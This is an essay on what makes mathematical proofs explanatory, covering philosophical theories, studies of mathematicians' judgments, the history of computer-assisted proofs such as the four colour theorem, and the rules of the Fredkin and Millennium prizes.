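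The drawing of the odd numbers passes Steiner's test. The k-th odd number is the number of cells needed to enlarge a square of side k − 1 to side k, and the theorem changes in an obvious way if you use rectangles or cubes. Steiner (1999) described explanatory proofs as generalisable ones in a mailing list post, *Sum of the first n positive integers*. He argued that inductive proofs in elementary number theory usually aren't explanatory, because you have to discover the theorem before you can prove it.

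But a defender of induction can use Steiner's criterion too. The philosopher James Robert Brown suspected that the step from n to n + 1 characterises the whole numbers better than anything else. Lange (2009) reports in *Why proofs by mathematical induction are generally not explanatory* that Brown thought induction was probably more explanatory than the picture for this theorem. Steiner never defined "family" or "characterising property" precisely enough to settle the matter.

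Marc Lange also objected that we can tell whether a proof explains its theorem by reading it, without working out what else the same method would prove. That seems right, although people who see why the drawing works will usually see how to alter it.

### Kitcher's unification

Philip Kitcher's theory is about whole bodies of knowledge. He held that science advances understanding by deriving many facts with "the same patterns of derivation again and again" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation*, 2008). On his theory, a proof explains its theorem if it follows a pattern from the best set of argument patterns. The best set makes the best trade-off between having few patterns and deriving many of the statements that mathematicians accept. The patterns must also be fairly specific, because a vague enough pattern would fit everything.

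Induction should do very well under Kitcher's theory, since one pattern of proof yields the formulas for the sum of the odd numbers, the sum of the squares and many others. Far fewer theorems can be proved with L-shaped layers. Kitcher wrote in 1975, before he developed this theory, that a proof by induction explains its theorem. One could reply that the pattern in the drawing is more specific, but then the result depends on how much weight specificity gets, and it is hard to see how to set that weight without first deciding which proof explains more.

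A more serious problem for Kitcher's theory comes from algebra. Real closed fields are number systems that share the basic algebraic properties of the real numbers. A general theorem lets mathematicians prove certain statements for the real numbers alone and transfer them to all the other systems, which is very economical. Yet Gregory Brumfiel refused to use this method in a 1979 book on the subject, because such proofs "might logically prove a result, but they do not explain it" for the other systems. Johannes Hafner and Paolo Mancosu used this case to argue that Kitcher's theory favours proofs that mathematicians reject as unexplanatory.

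Jamie Tappenden, who is more sympathetic to Kitcher, suggests that the quality of the patterns matters more than their number. This is plausible but leaves open what makes a pattern good. In fairness to Kitcher, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he did not design his theory to choose between two proofs of one theorem.

### Lange's salient feature

In *Explanatory Proofs and Beautiful Proofs* (Lange, 2016), Lange argues that asking why a theorem holds makes sense only when people find some feature of it striking. In many cases at least, an explanatory proof is then one that uses a similar feature of the original problem.

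One of his examples uses the keys 1 to 9 on a calculator. Typing the three digits of any row, column or main diagonal, starting from either end, and then typing them again backwards gives one of 16 numbers, such as 123321 or 951159. All 16 are divisible by 37. Dividing each one by 37 proves this but makes it look like a coincidence. A better proof uses the fact that the three digits are always evenly spaced, so they can be written as a, a + d and a + 2d. The six-digit number is then 1221 × (91a + 10d), and 1221 is 3 × 11 × 37. The result stands out because all 16 numbers share a property, and this proof derives that property from another one they share.

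Another example is a competition problem. A computer picks a random number p between 0 and 1, and someone makes a coin that lands heads with probability p and flips it 2,000 times. The chance of exactly 1,000 heads is 1/2001, as it is for every other number from 0 to 2,000. You can prove this with a page of calculus in which nearly everything cancels. The mathematician Paul Zeitz thought this proof shed no real light on the answer. In his preferred proof, the computer decides each flip by picking another random number, with heads if it is below p. There are now 2,001 random numbers, including p, and the number of heads is how many of the others are below p. All of them are picked the same way, so p is equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest or in any other position.

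On Lange's account, the drawing clearly explains the theorem about odd numbers better than the induction does. The theorem is striking because squares appear in it, and the drawing is made of squares. In the induction, n² appears only because it is already in the formula being proved. Of the three accounts so far, this one best captures why people prefer the drawing.

Its weakness is that different people find different things striking. A reader who already thinks of 1, 3, 5 and 7 as the differences between consecutive squares may see nothing in the theorem that needs explaining. D'Alessandro adds that a fact can seem dull until someone finds a deep reason for it. We would surely call that reason an explanation, even though nobody had thought the fact needed one.

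### Does induction ever explain?

Lange (2009) hoped to settle the dispute over induction with an argument that assumes very little about explanation. Its main assumption is that if one fact helps to explain another, the second cannot also help to explain the first.

Induction normally begins at 1, but it could just as well begin at 5. The first five odd numbers add up to 25, which is 5². From there you can go up as before, and you can also go down, because if the first k odd numbers add up to k², removing the last one, 2k − 1, leaves k² − 2k + 1, which is (k − 1)². This covers every whole number, so the proof is valid.

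Lange argues that if the usual induction explains the theorem, so does the version that starts from 5, since the two differ only in where they start. In the usual proof, the case of 1 helps explain the whole theorem, and therefore the case of 5, while in the other proof the case of 5 helps explain the case of 1. This would be circular, so neither proof can be explanatory.

Philosophers have objected to several parts of this argument. Alan Baker replies that the version starting from 5 has to work both up and down from 5, so it is less unified and may explain less. This reply is too weak as it stands. Baker needs this version to explain nothing, because there would still be a circle even if it explained only a little.

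Hoeltje, Schnieder and Steinberg (2013), in *Explanation by induction?*, make a better objection by rejecting Lange's assumption that a general statement explains its instances. It is at least as natural to think that the general theorem is true because each instance is. In that case, the case of 1 could help explain the theorem without explaining the case of 5. Dougherty, in *What inductive explanations could not be*, argues instead that the two proofs are the same explanation presented in two ways, so there are no rival explanations to form a circle.

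Lange's argument also counts against one way of reading the drawing. You can start with a 5 by 5 square, add layers to reach the larger squares and peel layers off to reach the smaller ones. If being able to start at an arbitrary place stops the induction from explaining the result, it stops this reading from explaining it too. The drawing avoids the problem only if you take an n by n square as given and cut it into all its layers at once, because then no case depends on another. So Lange's argument, if it works, separates proofs that treat every case directly from proofs that get to each case from its neighbour, and doesn't show that pictures explain better than algebra.

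### Avigad's abilities

In *Mathematical Understanding*, Avigad (2026) says that understanding some mathematics means having certain abilities. Someone who understands a proof can justify each step, see how a person might have found the proof, and find others like it. Avigad quotes Henri Poincaré, who observed that most people, after checking every step of an argument, also want to know why the steps come in that order.

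Avigad's own example goes back to the Greek mathematician Diophantus. The numbers 5 and 13 are both sums of two squares, 2² + 1² and 3² + 2², and so is their product, 65 = 7² + 4². The same holds for any two sums of two squares, because

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

Anyone can check this by multiplying out the brackets, but Avigad thinks it leaves the result mysterious. Another proof uses numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is a square root of −1. The norm of such a number is a² + b². A short calculation shows that the norm of a product of two of these numbers is the product of their norms, and the theorem follows. A reader of this proof also learns to work in a larger number system, which is a fundamental method in number theory.

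On this approach, we need not rank the two proofs about odd numbers, because induction gives the reader a way to verify formulas and the drawing gives a way to find them. This may be why Brown and Steiner reached opposite conclusions from such similar examples. The approach also fits Thurston's view that progress consists in helping people think about mathematics.

The drawback of Avigad's account is that it involves a great many abilities and has no common scale for comparing them. If one proof helps ten specialists a lot and another helps a thousand students a little, we can't use it to decide which gives more understanding. Avigad accepts that mathematical abilities are hard to describe rigorously, and his paper is more a research programme than a finished theory. The account's great advantage is that abilities can show up in tests.

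### Do mathematicians agree?

Philosophers often write as if it were obvious which proofs are explanatory. If it is, mathematicians should agree about them. In an early study of how mathematicians appraise proofs, published in 2015, Matthew Inglis and Andrew Aberdein asked 255 mathematicians to rate how accurately each of 80 adjectives described a proof they had recently read. Mathematicians tended to call a proof explanatory if they also found it useful, precise and not too intricate. Words such as "striking" and "ingenious" belonged to a separate group, which suggests that mathematicians don't simply use "explanatory" to mean "beautiful".

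In a second study, published in 2016, 112 mathematicians rated the same proof on 20 adjectives, and Inglis and Aberdein found no sign of strong agreement. *As Thurston says…* treats this as a challenge to philosophers who assume a consensus. But "explanatory" was not one of the adjectives, so the result is only indirect evidence about explanation.

The most direct evidence comes from Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*. They used comparative judgement, in which people compare two things at a time instead of marking each one. The method relies on the finding that people are better at comparing two things, such as the warmth of two rooms, than at judging one in isolation.

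The researchers recruited 38 mathematicians, 16 from the University of Auckland and 22 from Rutgers University. Each mathematician saw 20 random pairs from a set of nine proofs of the same statement: if x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 2x − 2, then x = 1 or x = 4. They chose the proof in each pair that better explained why the statement holds. The researchers told them not to focus on how a particular audience might receive the proof.

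A statistical model turned the 760 choices into a score for each proof. Only the gaps between scores are meaningful. If two proofs are 1 point apart, the model predicts that the higher-scoring one will win about 73 per cent of the time.

| Proof | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prose, rearranging and factorising the equation | 1.52 |
| One line, stating the factorised equation | 1.23 |
| Substituting y + 1 for x | 1.01 |
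| By contradiction, showing that a third solution would make 1 equal 0 | 0.78 |
| Showing that the equation fails for any other x | 0.56 |
| Two columns, with the same argument as the prose proof in more detail | −0.18 |
| Taylor series, a tool from calculus | −0.25 |
| Visual, reshaping a cube into a box | −1.97 |
| Computer approximation of the solutions | −2.70 |

To measure agreement, Mejía Ramos and colleagues split the mathematicians at random into two halves, calculated scores from each half and correlated the two sets. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean none. Over 1,000 random splits, the average correlation was 0.947. It was 0.929 among pure mathematicians and 0.803 among applied ones. The scores from Auckland and Rutgers had a correlation of 0.909.

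These figures are high, but they describe group averages, which smooth out individual differences. The standard Spearman–Brown formula gives a rough estimate of how well individuals would agree. If the averages of two groups of 19 correlate at 0.947, the judgments of two people working alone would correlate at only about 0.5. Part of the shortfall is probably due to chance, since each person saw only 20 pairs.

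It is also unclear what the mathematicians were agreeing about. The prose and two-column proofs contain the same argument, yet the prose version scored 1.70 points higher, enough to be chosen over the other about 85 per cent of the time. Experts may have found the much greater detail of the two-column version tedious. So the scores partly reflect how easy a proof is to read, despite the instructions.

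The proof by contradiction also easily beat the picture, even though philosophers often present pictures as explanatory and proofs by contradiction as unexplanatory. But this compares only one picture with one proof by contradiction, and reshaping a cube is a clumsy way to solve an equation. The drawing of the odd numbers might do far better. The study did not include an inductive proof, so it cannot settle the argument between Lange and his critics.

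Any mathematician can follow all nine proofs in a few minutes. Mejía Ramos and colleagues point out that if explanation depends on what the reader understands, agreement should be lower for complex or specialised proofs, where readers differ more in what they know. They leave testing this to future research.

### What a prize committee could measure

A committee that wanted to reward insight would have a harder task than these 38 mathematicians, who compared nine proofs of one simple statement. A famous problem usually has only one proof when it is first solved, and a jury for a recognition prize such as the Fields Medal has to compare work on entirely different questions. We can infer little about either situation from the high agreement in the experiment.

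It does suggest how a committee might judge proofs. Asking judges to compare proofs seems more promising than asking for marks out of ten, and having several judges helps. By the same rough formula, the judgments of two panels of five would have correlated at about 0.8 on the nine proofs. This method could work quite well for choosing the clearest of several accounts of a known proof.

People are not perfectly reliable judges of correctness either. Earlier research by Inglis and others found that pure and applied mathematicians differ in how they evaluate even elementary proofs. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* found that mathematicians' judgements of students' proofs depend partly on the goals of the course and the type of assessment. Marking students' work differs from refereeing a research paper, but this finding shows that judgements about proofs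 can depend on more than the written argument.

Disputes about whether a proof is correct can be settled. A critic can point to a faulty step, and the author must either repair it or give up the proof. If the proof is written in Lean, a program can check every step, which Avigad describes as a clear signal that needs no human judgement. There is no similar test for insight. Ten judges may all prefer the same proof because it is short and pleasant to read, and still overlook the one whose method will matter in twenty years. Sponsors therefore have a practical reason to base prizes on correctness, even if they care more about ideas.

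Avigad's account suggests the nearest thing to an independent test of insight, which is to see what new things people can do after studying a proof. A teacher could try this in an afternoon with the odd numbers by showing one class the induction and another the drawing, then asking both for the sum of the first n even numbers. For a major theorem, a committee would have to wait until enough specialists had learned the proof and tried its methods on their own problems, which could take years.

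## How did mathematicians receive computer proofs before 2025?

Four computer proofs are now old enough to judge by what people have done with them: those of the four colour theorem (1976), the Robbins conjecture (1996), the Kepler conjecture (1998) and the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem (2016). People objected to such proofs for two reasons, which they often confused. They distrusted the proofs, because one that nobody can read in full may contain a mistake that nobody will find. They also complained that the proofs lacked insight, an objection people can raise even when a proof is correct. Formal checking has largely dealt with the distrust but has done much less about the lack of insight.

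### How a computer settled the four colour problem

The four colour theorem states that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that countries sharing a stretch of border have different colours. Francis Guthrie suggested it in 1852 after colouring the counties of England. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, but Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw in it 11 years later.

The eventual proof kept Kempe's plan. If some maps needed five colours, one of them would be the smallest. A group of countries is "reducible" if, whenever you have coloured the rest of the map with four colours, you can colour the group with them too, perhaps after swapping some colours outside it. The smallest five-colour map can't contain a reducible group, because the rest of the map is smaller and so needs only four colours. So it is enough to find a list of reducible groups such that every map contains at least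 one.

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois found such a list in 1976. They used discharging, a method Heinrich Heesch had invented, to show that no map can avoid it. You give each country with k sides a charge of 6 − k, so a five-sided country gets 1, a six-sided one gets 0 and a seven-sided one gets −1. If exactly three countries meet at every corner, which is the only case that matters, the charges add up to 12. You then move charge between nearby countries according to fixed rules. The total is still 12, so some country must end up with a positive charge. Finally, you show that this can happen only near a group on the list.

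Appel and Haken did this part by hand, using 487 rules and examining about 10,000 neighbourhoods. The computer tested whether the groups were reducible. George Birkhoff had done this by hand in 1913 for a group of four countries surrounded by a ring of six others. That ring has 31 essentially different colourings, of which 16 extend directly to the group and the other 15 do so after some swaps. A ring of 14 countries has 199,291 colourings.

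Appel and Haken's tests took about 1,200 hours of computer time, according to *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (Wilson, 2016). They estimated that a person working 40 hours a week would need about five years to check one of the harder groups by hand. Their published list had 1,482 groups, with 450 more pages of diagrams and explanations on microfiche.

### Polite applause

Haken presented his and Appel's computer proof of the four-color theorem at a meeting in Toronto in August 1976. Donald Albers, who reported on the event, expected "a great ovation" but heard polite applause. Many mathematicians told Albers they were uneasy because hundreds of pages of print-out might hide an error, and they hoped somebody would find a much shorter proof. The head of one mathematics department refused to let Appel and Haken meet his graduate students. He argued that no first-rate mathematician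 would now look for a decent proof, because it was too late to be first.

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer proof of the four-color theorem had made mathematics an empirical subject, in which running a program is a kind of experiment. Nobody can check that proof step by step, so people must rely on evidence that the machine worked properly. But readers of a long handwritten proof also rely on evidence that its author was careful. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) argues that a program's output can justify a theorem a priori, that is, without relying on observation.

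The part of the proof done by hand caused more concern than the computer's part. Appel's daughter Laurel checked 700 pages of the hand work and found about 800 mistakes, most of them typing errors. She corrected all but 50 herself, and the rest took five days to repair. Ulrich Schmidt, a student, later verified about 40 per cent of the discharging argument in a year. He found a mistake that took Haken two weeks to correct, which probably started the rumours that the whole proof was wrong.

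In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to check Appel and Haken's proof of the four-color theorem, gave up after a week and spent a year finding their own. Their proof needs only 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules. They used a computer for the discharging as well, because they trusted it more than people to work through so many cases. In *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, Thomas called the chance of the same computer error occurring on every machine "infinitesimally small" compared with the chance of a human error.

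But Georges Gonthier points out in *Formal Proof* that rerunning a program cannot reveal a mistake in the program itself. To remove this last doubt, he wrote a formal proof of the entire four color theorem, including the correctness of the programs, and finished it in 2005 using the proof assistant Coq. Tymoczko could still object that Coq has to run on a physical machine. However, people use Coq to check many other proofs, so its faults have more chances to show up than faults in Appel and Haken's programs, which were used for only one proof.

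### Was it doubt or disappointment?

The controversy was about doubt as well as understanding, though Thurston thought doubt had little to do with it. The mathematicians in Toronto said they were worried about errors, and Wilson reports that Robertson's group was concerned that the proof was still not fully accepted.

But people remained dissatisfied after the doubts had gone, as Thurston's view of what they most wanted would predict. *Coloring graphs using topology* (2014) quotes Paul Erdős, who wrote in 1991 that he would be much happier with a computer-free proof but accepted the computer proof, since "beggars cannot be choosers". Carsten Thomassen and five colleagues published another computer proof in March 2026. Thomassen told Quanta Magazine, in *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026), that he still wants one without a computer and will never stop thinking about it.

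The writer and mathematician Ian Stewart complained that Appel and Haken's proof makes the theorem look like "a kind of monstrous coincidence", because the proof contains a list that works but gives no reason why there should be one. Gonthier's formal proof doesn't resolve this complaint, because it follows the approach of Robertson's team and uses the same 633 groups.

Even so, mathematicians have learned a lot from these proofs. Discharging became a standard tool in graph theory, the study of networks, and each major new proof came with a faster way to colour maps. The times below assume a million steps a second.

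| Proof | Groups on the list | Steps to colour n countries | Time for 1,000 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appel and Haken, 1977 | 1,482 | about n⁴ | over 11 days |
| Robertson and colleagues, 1997 | 633 | about n² | 1 second |
| Thomassen and colleagues, 2026 | 8,202 | about n log n | 0.01 seconds |

The 2026 proof has by far the longest list of the three. The mathematicians behind it looked for groups that a program could remove from the map at the same time without interfering with one another, and found them in regions that earlier researchers had neglected. They are now using the same techniques on maps drawn on other surfaces, such as a doughnut. So a proof can depend more on computers than its predecessors and still contain more that people can use.

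Formalising the theorem also led Gonthier to what seems to be a new definition of flatness. Textbook proofs rely on pictures of maps, which Coq cannot use, so he had to describe a flat map purely by how its corners, edges and countries connect. Working out this theory of maps took a few years, while formalising the enormous reducibility check took only a few months of part-time work. His discoveries help explain how the proof works, though they don't remove Stewart's coincidence.

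### A proof short enough to check by hand

The Robbins conjecture is about Boolean algebra, the rules for "or" and "not" in logic. Write x + y for "x or y", and n(x) for "not x". In the 1930s Herbert Robbins conjectured that all the rules follow from just three:

x + y = y + x

(x + y) + z = x + (y + z)

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

The last rule holds in ordinary logic because "neither x nor y" and "y but not x" together cover every case in which x is false, so denying both gives x. Deriving all the other rules from these three is harder. Robbins couldn't do it, and neither could the logician Alfred Tarski and his students.

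William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory gave the Robbins problem to a program called EQP on 2 October 1996, and it produced a proof eight days later. Veroff (2002), in *Robbins Algebra*, explains that McCune relied on earlier results showing that certain simpler conditions were enough to settle the problem. One was that some x and y satisfy n(x + y) = n(x). EQP assumed the opposite, that n(x + y) never equals n(x), and drew consequences from this and Robbins's rules until it reached a contradiction (Zanardini, *Computational Logic*). The run took 678,232 seconds and generated about 18,000 formulas.

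The proof had only about 15 steps, and McCune and several other mathematicians confirmed it by hand. It was still hard to follow because the steps depend on complicated substitutions that few people would think of trying. McCune later published simpler versions, but according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Robbins equation*, all the proofs known by 2000 were still based on EQP's.

Experts had checked the short proof line by line, but people still had no way of their own to prove the theorem. This is the clearest evidence that distrust and lack of insight are separate problems. However, people may have lacked their own proof because few were interested enough to look for one. A 1996 forum post, *breakthrough in AI*, described the problem as on the fringe between mathematics and logic.

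### Ninety-nine per cent certain

The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74 per cent of the space. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved it in 1998. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) describes the original proof as a long mathematical text with three major pieces of computer code. It ran to about 250 pages and 3 gigabytes of programs and data. The argument reduces the infinitely many possible arrangements to a finite list of potential counterexamples, which computers then rule out.

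The referees could not check all of Hales's proof. SciLogs' *Automatizing proofs from Aristotle to the 21st century* describes them as giving Hales "99 out of 100". Their remaining doubts were entirely about whether the proof was correct. The full proof did not appear in print until 2006.

Hales had already announced a remedy in January 2003. His project, Flyspeck, aimed to write a formal proof, and it grew into a large international collaboration after a conference in Hanoi in 2009. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) describes the proof, which the team completed in 2014 using the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle. The main argument, which an ordinary processor can check in about five hours, reduces the conjecture to three claims that need heavy computation. The team also verified those claims formally.

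Flyspeck formally verified Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which the referees had been unable to certify fully. The project also led Hales to reorganise the argument, which he published as a book-length "blueprint for formal proofs". But the formal proof still depends on enormous calculations and gives no simple reason why equal spheres can't be packed more densely than the way grocers stack oranges.

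### Two hundred terabytes

The mathematician Ronald Graham offered a prize for determining whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. For example, 3, 4 and 5 can't all be red, because 9 + 16 = 25. More than two decades later, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* that no such colouring exists. You can colour the numbers up to 7,824 in this way, but not those up to 7,825.

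There are 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways to colour the numbers up to 7,825. That total has 2,356 digits, so no computer could try them all. Heule and colleagues instead turned the question into a formula in logic. Each number has a variable that is true if the number is red and false if it is blue. For 3, 4 and 5, the formula requires at least one of the three variables to be true and at least one to be false, and likewise for every other triple. A suitable colouring exists only if some choice of true and false satisfies the whole formula. They used a method called cube-and-conquer, which splits such a problem into a huge number of smaller cases and solves each one separately. This took about two days on 800 processor cores.

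The proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. A person reading 50 characters a second without stopping would need about 127,000 years to read it. The researchers also published a 68-gigabyte file that anyone can use to rebuild the proof and check it by computer.

Other researchers soon removed most of the remaining reasons to distrust the proof. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes how they reconstructed it and ran it through a formally verified checker. They confirmed in 12 minutes that the proof's million cases covered every possibility, but checking the cases took 2,608 days of processor time. The result also depends on the formula matching the original question, which in this case a reader can check in a few minutes.

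The proof is nearly useless, however, to anyone who wants to know why the limit is 7,825. Researchers can mainly reuse the search method, especially the rules for deciding how to split the problem. These rules are useful to people who write such programs, but offer little insight into Pythagorean triples.

### What the Fredkin prizes demanded

Graham had asked a yes-or-no question, so a proof that nobody could read was enough to answer it. The Fredkin Foundation wanted more from a machine. In January 1984, Amarel announced in *Fredkin Prize for Computer Math Discovery* that a committee led by the computer scientist Woody Bledsoe would set the rules for a prize to encourage the use of computers in mathematical research. One member, Paul Halmos, believed that a good proof helps explain why its theorem is true, according to *Passages of Proof*.

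The American Mathematical Society took over the foundation's three prizes for automatic theorem proving in the mid-1980s. The AMS's *Automatic Theorem Proving Prizes* describes the Milestone Prize for foundational work and the Current Prize for promising research. The most ambitious was the Leibniz Prize, for a "substantial" theorem that a computer played a major role in proving.

The prize required a theorem that brought some insight as well as a correct proof. The result had to be good enough for a leading journal and a candidate for an established AMS prize or even a Fields Medal. The proof had to be at least as sophisticated as those of classical theorems when they first appeared, and the program had to play more than an auxiliary role. The terms also listed contributions that would qualify, including new techniques, meaningful definitions, interesting intermediate results and "perspectives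 of wider application". One of these was enough, and the list was open to contributions that nobody could yet foresee.

The AMS lists winners for the Milestone and Current prizes, but none for the Leibniz Prize. Of the four proofs here, EQP's probably came closest to meeting the Leibniz Prize's standard for the machine's role, because the program found the central argument itself. But the Robbins conjecture was hardly important enough for a Fields Medal. In the four colour proof, Appel and Haken planned the work and the computer mostly tested cases, although they later recalled that its strategies were often "far more clever" than those they would have tried.

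The terms would also have been hard to apply. The foundation had a similar prize for a computer chess champion, where game results could decide the winner. A jury for the Leibniz Prize would have had to judge how sophisticated a proof was and where its methods might lead. According to the terms, the computer's required role was "difficult to define precisely".

Funding for all three prizes eventually ended. In May 2026, Riehl announced in *Milestone Prize in Formal Verification* that the AMS had revived the Milestone Prize with new funding. It now pays $5,000 a year for influential work in formal verification, which makes proofs easier to trust. The Leibniz Prize had offered money for a machine's theorem that would also give mathematicians new ideas.

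## What do the Millennium Prizes pay for, and how did earlier prizes differ?

The Millennium Prizes have a test that is much easier to apply than the Leibniz Prize's demand for insight. A solver has to answer a precisely stated question, and other mathematicians have to accept the answer. The Clay Institute expects that answering such hard questions will take new ideas, but it doesn't require them. Some older competitions gave their juries more freedom, and Henri Poincaré won one of the most famous without answering the question it set.

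### Choosing seven questions

Landon Clay, a Boston businessman, and Arthur Jaffe, a mathematical physicist at Harvard, founded the Clay Mathematics Institute in September 1998. Jaffe recalls in *The Millennium Grand Challenge in Mathematics* (2006) that they first planned a book of 50 problems and would pay each write-up's author $1,000. The institute would pick out at most twelve special problems afterwards.

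Andrew Wiles, who sat on the institute's scientific advisory board, talked Jaffe out of an open competition, warning that powerful mathematicians might feel ignored and try to undermine the project. So the board, made up of Jaffe, Wiles, Alain Connes and Edward Witten, chose the problems itself, mostly in private. In the autumn of 1999 each member listed difficult, important, long-unsolved problems, and Jaffe remembers the Riemann hypothesis and the Poincaré conjecture appearing on every list. The board was less sure about P versus NP until outside experts told it that computer scientists and logicians both considered this the leading open question in their fields.

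Jaffe admits that personal taste played a part and that another board would have made a different list. In a mailing-list post six days after the announcement, *Clay Mathematics Institute $1,000,000 Prize problems*, Shipman (2000) thought nobody could seriously question those three problems, but that a different committee might easily have replaced the Hodge conjecture and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture.

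The board also had to decide how much each question should cover. The Poincaré conjecture, for example, is a special case of Thurston's geometrization conjecture. The members could also have included part of the Langlands programme, a large web of conjectures linking number theory to other fields, with the Riemann hypothesis. Their rule of thumb was to ask each question in its simplest form whenever that made mathematical and scientific sense.

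This choice affects what the prizes pay for. Proving geometrization requires a method that works for every three-dimensional space, whereas a proof of the Poincaré conjecture might depend on a trick that works only for the sphere. Either proof would earn the same million dollars. Simple questions do have advantages, since the public can grasp them more easily and there is less room to argue about whether someone has answered them. The board lost nothing by its choice, because Perelman proved both conjectures, although the prize required only a proof of Poincaré.

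### A million dollars each

Jaffe originally wanted a prize fund that grew every year, which would have made later solutions worth more. When someone solved a problem, the institute would divide the fund by the number of problems remaining and pay out one share. If the institute had added $350,000 a year and the fund had earned no interest, a first solution after ten years would have earned $500,000, and a second after 26 years about $1.4 million.

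Jaffe changed his mind in April 2000, weeks before the announcement. The publisher Faber & Faber had offered a million dollars for a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, to promote a new book. The offer lasted only two years, so Faber could cover it with insurance instead of cash, and nobody claimed the money. But newspapers had reported the offer, and Jaffe worried that it would overshadow a prize with no impressive sum attached. He proposed offering seven million dollars from the start. He thought the problems were so hard that there was "little worry that many of them would be solved" in the foreseeable future.

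Because the sum is fixed, the institute pays the same for a problem solved in five years as for one that takes a century. The growing fund would at least have tied the reward loosely to difficulty. Neither scheme tied the reward to how much mathematicians learned from the solution.

### What a solver has to do

The Clay Mathematics Institute's current rules, *Millennium Prize Description and Rules*, date from September 2018. They require a complete solution to the problem as its official description defines it. A paper on a closely related question doesn't count, however good it is, so a proof that solutions of a simplified version of the Navier–Stokes equations always stay smooth would not win the prize.

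The solution must appear in a "qualifying outlet", normally a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute. The outlet must have named editors, including someone who knows the field well enough to find suitable referees, and a published refereeing process in which experts verify the paper. It must also be on the list kept by MathSciNet, a database of mathematical literature. The institute can relax these conditions if experts advise it that a published solution is probably correct. Authors can't submit their work to the institute or ask it for a ruling.

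Mathematicians then have at least two years to examine the solution, and during this time it must achieve general acceptance "in the global mathematics community". To decide whether it has, the institute may look at articles and books by independent researchers, discussions at conferences, awards for the solution and any other sign of consensus. The institute expects any plausible solution to be "effectively unmissable".

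The institute waits until all this has happened before deciding whether to appoint a committee. The committee must have at least three members, two of them experts in the area. It examines the solution and reports to the institute, which makes the final decision. The institute doesn't have to explain its decision, and it normally keeps its deliberations secret for 50 years.

Jaffe explains that the founders wanted the mathematical community to accept a solution before the institute asked experts whether it was valid or who deserved credit. This order is sensible because a small committee can miss a mistake in a long proof, while hundreds of specialists with their own reasons for studying it are less likely to.

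### Counterexamples, earlier work and eligibility

P versus NP and the Navier–Stokes problem are open-ended questions, so a proof in either direction can win the prize. The other five ask for a proof of something mathematicians expected to be true. If someone finds a counterexample to one of these, the institute may award the full prize if the counterexample settles the problem. If the problem still stands after a small change, such as excluding a special case, the finder may get a small award from other funds. According to Shipman, the original rules reserved the full prize for positive solutions, except for P versus NP.

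A counterexample can be very valuable even when a revised version of the problem remains open. Poincaré's counterexample to his own first claim about spheres led him to the question that became the Poincaré conjecture, which mathematicians worked on for a century. If his first claim had been a Millennium problem, the counterexample would probably have earned him only the small award.

In its rules, the institute also promises to pay special attention to whether a solution "depends crucially on insights published prior" to it. If the solution depends on someone else's work, the institute may mention that work in the prize citation or include its author in the award. It can divide the money among several solvers or their heirs, or award nothing if it can't settle who deserves the credit.

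Any person can win except serving members of the institute's boards and people whom American tax law treats as too closely connected to it. The 2018 rules don't mention machines. Jaffe's first draft, from June 1998, explicitly limited the prize to individuals "as distinct from an organization".

### Where understanding comes in

The word "understanding" does not appear in the rules. "Insights" appears once, in the clause on earlier work, where it affects only who shares the prize. The prizes do not pay for partial progress, or for a new theory that leaves the question open. A proof that 99 per cent of the zeta function's important zeros lie on Riemann's line would be sensational, but it would not qualify for the million dollars.

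The Millennium Prizes require understanding only indirectly, because a solution must be generally accepted. Before formal proofs became practical, mathematicians could rarely accept a long argument until some of them had understood it. If independent researchers wrote books about a solution and discussed it at conferences, they had almost certainly learned something from it.

According to the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), issued on 4 December, the principles behind the prize rules concern correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". The founders may well have assumed that acceptance would come from understanding, but the rules require only acceptance. In November mathematicians became confident in the Riemann proof within a day, long before they could understand it, so the institute can no longer assume that a proof that is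 accepted is also understood.

### How Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture

The only completed award is Perelman's. His proof is the best example of what the founders hoped for, because he settled the question with ideas that mathematicians could use elsewhere. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reported on 3 December that nobody had yet collected a prize for the AI solutions.

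He started from Ricci flow, which Richard Hamilton introduced to geometry in 1982. It changes the shape of a space over time according to the equation

∂g/∂t = −2 Ric(g)

Here g is the rule for measuring distances inside the space, and Ric(g) measures how the space curves. Distances shrink where the curvature is positive, as on a sphere, and they shrink faster where the space is more sharply curved. For a round three-dimensional sphere of radius r, r² falls by 4 per unit of time under this equation. A sphere that starts with radius 2 has r² = 4 − 4t, so its radius is about 1.41 at time 1/2, and it vanishes at time 1.

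The Clay Mathematics Institute (2010) compares how Ricci flow evens out curvature to how heat spreads through an object until the temperature is the same everywhere. Hamilton proved that if a space has positive curvature everywhere and all its loops shrink to a point, the flow makes it rounder until it is almost a perfect sphere. This proved the Poincaré conjecture for such spaces.

Other spaces can develop a singularity along the way, where the curvature becomes infinite and the equation stops working. In a dumbbell shape, for example, the thin neck joining the two large balls is sharply curved around its narrow side, so it can pinch shut before the rest has become round. The natural remedy is to cut out the neck just before it pinches, cap the two ends and let the flow continue on each piece.

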